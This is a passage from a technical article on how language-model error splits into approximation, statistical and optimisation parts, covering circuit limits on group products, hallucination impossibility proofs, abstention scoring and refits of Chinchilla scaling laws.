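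If no shallow circuit can compute the product of every sequence g₁, …, g_n, none can be right on 90 per cent of random sequences either. Suppose we choose random group elements h₀, …, h_n and replace each g_i by h_(i−1)⁻¹ g_i h_i. Neighbouring h's cancel, so the new product is h₀⁻¹(g₁…g_n)h_n, and we can recover the original product from it because we know h₀ and h_n. The new sequence is uniformly random whatever the original was. A circuit that is right on 90 per cent of random sequences would therefore give us the right answer 90 per cent of the time on any given sequence. Repeating the procedure with new random elements and taking the most common answer would make the result almost certainly right.

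He, Fan and colleagues build on work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola to prove a stronger statement. If A₅ is hard for TC⁰ at all large lengths, then for any fixed k, the accuracy of one pass on random sequences of large length n is at most 1/60 + n^(−k), which is close to guessing. The approximation error is then close to 59/60 (0.983) under 0/1 loss and close to ln 60 (4.09 nats) under log-loss. The log-loss figure follows because the average of −ln p is at least −ln of the average p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. With constant precision, a similar result for parity needs no assumption, and accuracy approaches 1/2 as the input grows.

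A transformer can remove this approximation error by writing down the running product after each element, because each step only multiplies two elements. In He, Fan and colleagues' experiments, small transformers trained to do this got every test sequence right at lengths from 8 to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as guessing (1.7 per cent).

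Transformers trained to answer without written steps succeeded only on sequences of up to about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. This fits the theory, because a circuit can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so finish 128 elements in seven rounds. For sequences of bounded length, enough extra layers can replace the written steps.

Transformers that answer without written steps can also do poorly for reasons other than the circuit limit. TC⁰ circuits can compute the product exactly on another group of 60 elements, A₄ × Z₅, yet transformers that answered at once reached only 25 per cent accuracy at length 128. He, Fan and colleagues attribute this to training, which did not find the right circuit. They also gave the A₅ task in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, which were right at most 3 per cent of the time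 without written steps. These models did equally badly on the groups whose products TC⁰ circuits can compute, so their low score on A₅ is weak evidence of a circuit limit.

The same caution applies to their tests on school and competition mathematics. Removing the chain lowered the scores of four open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. This shows that these models rely on their written steps, but it doesn't show how well another network of the same depth could do in one pass, because nobody knows the lowest possible risk on these problems.

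### Average error on smooth targets and on text

Approximation theory bounds an average error directly, so its results need no such conversion. He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, consider targets with d inputs between 0 and 1 and smoothness α ≤ 1, where α = 1 roughly means a bounded slope. The number of inputs is fixed and the number of transformer layers may grow, which is the reverse of the circuit setting. A transformer needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/(4α)) layers to reach a root-mean-square error of ε on every such target, and on the order of ε^(−d/α) layers are enough.

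With α = 1, 20 inputs and an error of 0.1, these formulas give 10²⁰ and 100,000 layers if the hidden constants are 1. Halving the error multiplies the first number by about a million and the second by 32. The number of layers actually needed could be anywhere between the two. Under squared loss, an error of 0.1 corresponds to an approximation error of 0.01. These bounds are also for the worst target in the class, but they average the error over that target's inputs, so a wrong answer on a single input doesn't affect them.

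Tokens are separate symbols, so smoothness in text has to come from another source. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, obtain it by assuming that tokens with similar meanings have nearby vectors. In their model of text, the probability of the next token combines a factor common to all documents with a factor specific to each document. They split the risk of a transformer into an approximation error and a stochastic term, and bound both.

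Without structure of this kind, a model would have to learn the next-token probabilities separately for every combination of recent tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, far more than any document contains. Kong and colleagues bound the approximation error by construction, whereas Jiao and colleagues assume it away in their result for next-token prediction. However, most tokens in real text have a negligible chance of coming next, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their bounded functions cannot reproduce this.

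### Proofs that every model must hallucinate

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that computability theory makes this inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents several proofs of this kind. In these proofs, any output that differs from the correct answer counts as a hallucination.

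The basic proof uses diagonalisation. It lists all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the truth f so that f(sᵢ) differs from hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i, which makes every model in the class wrong on at least one prompt. The proof covers models of any size, architecture and training.

For each model, the proof guarantees an error on a different prompt, so its lower bound on the model's risk is the probability of that prompt. The probabilities of all prompts add up to 1, so they must approach zero along the list. If prompt s_i has probability 2^(−i−1), the proof guarantees that h₁₀₀ is wrong with probability at least 2^(−101), and the bounds for later models are smaller still. The infimum of these bounds is zero, so the theorem gives no positive lower bound on the approximation error.

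The approximation error is zero in a class that contains every finite lookup table, because some finite set of prompts accounts for all but a billionth of the probability, and some table has the right answer to each of them. The proof also defines the true function f from the list of models so that it contradicts each one, whereas facts about chemistry or history don't depend on which models exist. A larger class could include f itself.

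Mohsin and colleagues next argue that every model fails on infinitely many prompts, and conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Their formula mistakenly assigns prompt k to model k mod (k + 1), which equals k, so it guarantees only one failure per model. Assigning the prompts to models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on repairs the proof. But an infinite set of failures can still be rare. With this order, the proof guarantees only about 1,400 failures for model 0 in the first million prompts, or 0.14 per cent, and this guaranteed share falls as more prompts are included.

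A third proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm answers this correctly for all programs. Mohsin and colleagues show that any computable model must be wrong on infinitely many programs, because if it were wrong on only finitely many, a list of corrections would turn it into a complete solution. The correct answers do not depend on the list of models, so this is a more natural example. The approximation error is again zero if the class contains all finite tables, because for any distribution of questions some table gives the right answers for all but an arbitrarily small share of the probability. No general method can fill in that table, however. The difficulty is in finding the right function, and the decomposition counts the resulting error as statistical or optimisation error.

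Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model cannot store unlimited facts, and this limit does put a floor on risk. Suppose users ask equally often about each of m yes-or-no facts that have no pattern, and the network can store B bits. By information theory, the error rate e must satisfy 1 − H(e) ≤ B/m, where H(e) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability e. With half a bit per fact, even the best network is wrong about 11 per cent of the time on average. Different networks may get different facts wrong, but the total probability of those facts cannot fall below this level. Giving the system a database to search enlarges its class and can remove the floor.

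Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can abstain. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise reply that it doesn't know. It would be of limited use, but it would never state a falsehood. Diagonalisation still formally applies, since "I don't know" is not the correct answer to the prompt. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can abstain on the halting problem, but say that a refusal reveals incompleteness.

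The loss determines whether a model should abstain. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated confidence threshold. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

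## 2022 to 2026: scaling laws as estimates of the error terms

No theorem gives the approximation error of a real language model on real text. Developers estimate it instead, by training many models and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to their losses. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) proposed the best-known law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 transformers at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted

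L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the log-loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants fitted to the runs.

The form comes from a decomposition of risk. If f_N is the best transformer of size N and f_out is the one that training returns, then

R(f_out) = R(f*) + [R(f_N) − R(f*)] + [R(f_out) − R(f_N)].

Hoffmann and colleagues read E as the Bayes risk, which they call the entropy of natural text, and A/N^α as the approximation error. B/D^β represents the sum of the statistical and optimisation errors. Separating those two would require the empirical risk minimiser, which a single pass through the data never reaches. In a single pass, more data also means more training steps, so D measures both.

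The two exponents have little theoretical support. A theorem about two-layer networks suggests an approximation error proportional to 1/√N, and convergence rates for SGD suggest 1/√D, but the fitted exponents were 0.34 and 0.28 rather than 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed that the last bracket does not depend on N, whereas the statistical term in Barron's bound grows with the network. Under the 2022 formula, a larger network trained on the same amount of data never has a higher loss, so only the compute needed for training limits its size.

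### Two fits with similar totals and different splits

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, the approximation term is 406.4/4,868 = 0.083 and the last term is 410.7/2,517 = 0.163. Adding E = 1.69 gives a loss of 1.937.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the fit. They recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure and refitted the same formula. The table shows each set of constants applied to Chinchilla.

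| Constants | E | Approximation term | Data and training term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| 2024 refit | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Between the first row and the last, the predicted loss changes by 2 per cent, but the data and training term falls by more than half. Finite data and training account for two thirds of Chinchilla's excess risk under the published constants, and slightly less than half under the refit. Most of the loss that was reducible with more tokens under the first fit is part of the entropy term in the refit.

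Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 accounts for part of the discrepancy. The rest arose because the 2022 code averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of summing them. This made the optimiser stop too early, which added optimisation error to the estimates of the error terms. The same fault made the confidence intervals too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

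The refit is better, but some of its constants are still uncertain. For example, it estimates B at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. Over the range of the runs, a higher floor with a steeper data term gives almost the same curve as a lower floor with a shallower one, so the fit estimates the total loss much more precisely than the separate terms.

### Dividing a fixed computing budget

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. With C fixed, a larger model has to learn from fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

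αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Making the model 1 per cent larger lowers the approximation term by about α per cent, but it also means 1 per cent fewer tokens, which raises the other term by about β per cent. At the optimum the two changes cancel. This is Bottou and Bousquet's budget problem with the size of the class left free. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)).

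For Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the refit gives an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. This is close to DeepMind's actual split and to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter supported by Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods. The unrounded 2022 constants give an optimum of 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 per parameter. Under those same constants, the larger model's loss is only 0.003 nats above the optimum. The loss is so flat near its minimum that even a quite poor split of the budget raises it only slightly.

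A large enough imbalance between model size and data does raise the error. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for a similar compute budget. Under the refit, its approximation term is 0.050 and its data and training term is 0.132. These add up to 0.182, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla, whose extra data lowered the second term by more than its smaller size raised the first. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection of test texts, although it also used a better optimiser.

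Along the optimal path the excess risk falls roughly as C^(−0.18), so halving it takes about 49 times as much computation.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more tokens because small models are cheaper to run. According to the refit, a model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after training on 3.6 trillion tokens, which would take 30 per cent more training computation. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match that loss, because its approximation term alone would exceed Chinchilla's whole excess risk.

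### What the floor contains

Researchers estimate E by extrapolating the fitted curve to infinite N and D, so the estimate includes any error that all sizes of the architecture share.

A small example shows why the fit cannot detect this. Let y = x + 0.1s plus noise with variance 0.01, where x is uniform between 0 and 1, and s is +1 if two random bits differ and −1 if they are equal. The models add a staircase in x with m jumps to a linear function of the bits. No linear function of the bits helps with s, for the same reason as with exclusive-or. The best risk for each m is therefore

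0.01 + 0.01 + 1/(12(m + 1)²).

The last term is an exact power law, and the fitted floor is 0.02. Half of the floor is noise and half is approximation error, but no amount of data from this family of models could separate the two.

In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) call the floor, E, the best achievable loss, and equate it with the Bayes risk only if the model family can approximate any function. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) simply defines it as the Bayes risk. An output layer whose width stayed fixed as the rest of the model grew would be one source of error shared by the whole family. A richer architecture that got below a well-estimated E on the same text would prove that E was not all entropy, but no fit can prove that E is all entropy.

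*Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) points out that the Bayes risk varies with how much preceding text the model can see. If the models all read at most a few thousand tokens, E can at best estimate the entropy given that much context.

The extrapolation is also fragile, which makes the interpretation of the terms less reliable than the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) shifted every model's parameter count by up to 40 million in either direction, much as including or excluding token vectors would. The fitted E ranged from 1.565 to 1.897, a spread four times Chinchilla's approximation term, and α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. More realistic discrepancies, of up to 15 per cent in the counts, left the constants and the 20-token rule almost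 unchanged.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as those the standard procedure returned. At 300 times the largest training budget, the fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

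### Training recipes and data change the constants

The data also don't include f_N, the best network of size N. They show only what a particular training recipe found, so A/N^α describes the loss that the recipe would approach with unlimited tokens. If training keeps missing good networks that the class contains, as it does with parity, the fitted approximation error or entropy includes the shortfall. The exponent of 0.34 is therefore an empirical estimate for that recipe, not a theorem about transformers. Hoffmann and colleagues found different slopes for the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs.

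The learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the training steps shrink, once changed the main conclusion about how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised spending a tenfold increase in budget on a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. They used the same schedule for every model and read off losses part-way through. Those losses were higher than a schedule of the right length would have given, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to each run and concluded that model size and data should grow equally. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) first selects the best training settings for each pair of model size N and data size D, to keep such optimisation errors out of the fit.

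When a model trains on repeated data, a single D can't describe both the amount of training and the amount of distinct data, because rereading a passage adds a training step but no new information about the population. Chinchilla went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times, though this text was a tiny part of its data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) associates single-pass training with the early era of language models, when computing power was scarcer relative to text.

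Each corpus is a different population with its own Bayes risk. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on the web corpus C4, with α and β set equal, and found an E of 1.87 and an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter at every budget. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that higher-quality data lower the optimal number of tokens per parameter. The optimum also depends on the architecture. For diffusion models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's rule.

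### Laws in which size and data interact

In the 2022 formula, the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Skaling*. In a public set of 404 runs, increasing N and D together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The formula was accurate in the middle of the range but wrong by several per cent where model size and data were most out of proportion. For a loss near 2, an error of 5 per cent is 0.1 nats, which is more than Chinchilla's approximation term.

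Their replacement has one more constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With unlimited data, the excess is (A/N^α)^k, which is the approximation error under the same reading as before. The remainder of the excess comes from finite data and training, and it now depends on N. The interaction they found requires k below 1, which makes this remainder rise with model size. Suppose, for illustration, that k = 1/2 and both terms in the bracket are 0.01. The excess is 0.141, of which 0.1 is approximation error and 0.041 is the remainder. A larger model that cuts the first term to 0.0025 halves the approximation error to 0.05, but the remainder rises to 0.062.

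The new law cut the average prediction error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on the three largest runs in Meta's set, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent on seven large runs in the public set.

Li and Maddison get a similar interaction from a simple model of training, which replaces the network with a quadratic function that has infinitely many directions. Direction n starts with an error of P/n^p, and a model of size N can adjust only the first N directions, so the approximation error is the sum of P/n^p over all n > N. Each training step shrinks the error in the adjustable directions, faster in the early ones, and the error left in them after K steps is the second term. The third term comes from the noise of small batches and is inversely proportional to the batch size. Extra directions help only if training runs long enough to fit them, so model size and training length reinforce each other.

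Li and Maddison fitted this law to small runs and predicted runs with up to 1,024 times the computation. Its error there was less than a third of the 2022 formula's, although it fitted the small runs less closely. The two were equally accurate for extrapolations of up to about twentyfold. The models had at most 2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens. Good predictions do not prove that the three terms match the errors of a real transformer, since the law is derived by assuming the power laws and independent noise that make the sum solvable.

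The table lists the main forms as of late 2026. Mlodozeniec and Frei call the plain sum arguably still the most popular, and cite several recent studies that use the coupled form. According to Videau and colleagues, leading laboratories rely almost exclusively on a law that depends only on computation, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives the maximum form, which implies that expanding one resource far beyond the other brings no benefit.

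| Form | Predicted loss | What it gives for the approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | E + A/N^α + B/D^β | A/N^α, if E is pure entropy |
| Coupled sum | E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | (A/N^α)^k, on the same condition |
| Computation only | E + A/C^a | Nothing separate |
| Maximum | E + max(A/N^α, B/D^β) | A/N^α, on the same condition |
| Quadratic model | E + three sums | The sum over directions beyond N |

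### Deriving the exponents

*Effective Frontiers* traces the power laws to the data. If the k-th most common pattern in text has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.3), and a model learns the N most common patterns, then the share of text it gets wrong falls as N^(−0.3). *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) similarly builds a scaling law from approximation and estimation errors, assuming power laws for the strength of successive components. These derivations explain how one power law produces another, but the exponent still has to be measured.

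Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured the relevant exponents in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−b). In a sample of D tokens, random fluctuations have a size of about 1/√D, so correlations are detectable only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)). The entropy of the next token given n previous ones approaches its limit as n^(−g). A model that can use context only up to the detectable distance therefore has an excess loss proportional to

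D^(−g/(2b)).

This matched the learning curves of small transformers on children's stories and Wikipedia articles, without any constant fitted to those curves. It explains only the effect of limited data, because the models were large enough and trained long enough that other sources of error were negligible. It also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks. They estimated g from the losses of trained transformers, so an error shared by all transformers could affect that estimate.

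*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) treats the optimisation error explicitly. The excess risk falls exponentially with computation C while training is the bottleneck. Once data are the bottleneck, it falls as C^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as much computation. The proof covers regression with squared loss and networks whose features barely change during training, and it has no separate approximation term. For a simpler class, linear recurrent networks, *Learning from Transients* (2026) gives an exact decomposition that includes approximation, optimisation and sampling errors and two cross terms. The cross terms can be negative, so even for these networks the errors do not simply add up as they do in the 2022 formula.

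### Measuring disagreement between models

The variance part of the excess can be measured without knowing E. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared similar models, many of which differed only in their random seed. They averaged the models' log-probabilities and rescaled the result, which gives the central prediction of the bias-variance decomposition for log-loss. The variance is the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of this combined prediction. Across model families, it fell slowly with model size N, as N to a power between −0.08 and −0.20.

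The error that remains after combining the models fell faster than the disagreement between them. Among models trained on C4, a tenfold increase in size cut the disagreement by 31 per cent and the remaining error by 42 per cent. The 42 per cent figure depends on E, for which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues considered values from 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte of text.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues loosely identify the remaining error with the models' limited capacity. Strictly, this error is a bias, so it includes estimation bias as well as approximation error. For example, models trained on the same text can share mistakes caused by that text. They also tried interpreting the scaling law's size term in two ways, as the shared error alone and as the whole excess risk of a single model. Both versions fitted the losses equally well at the scale of their experiments.
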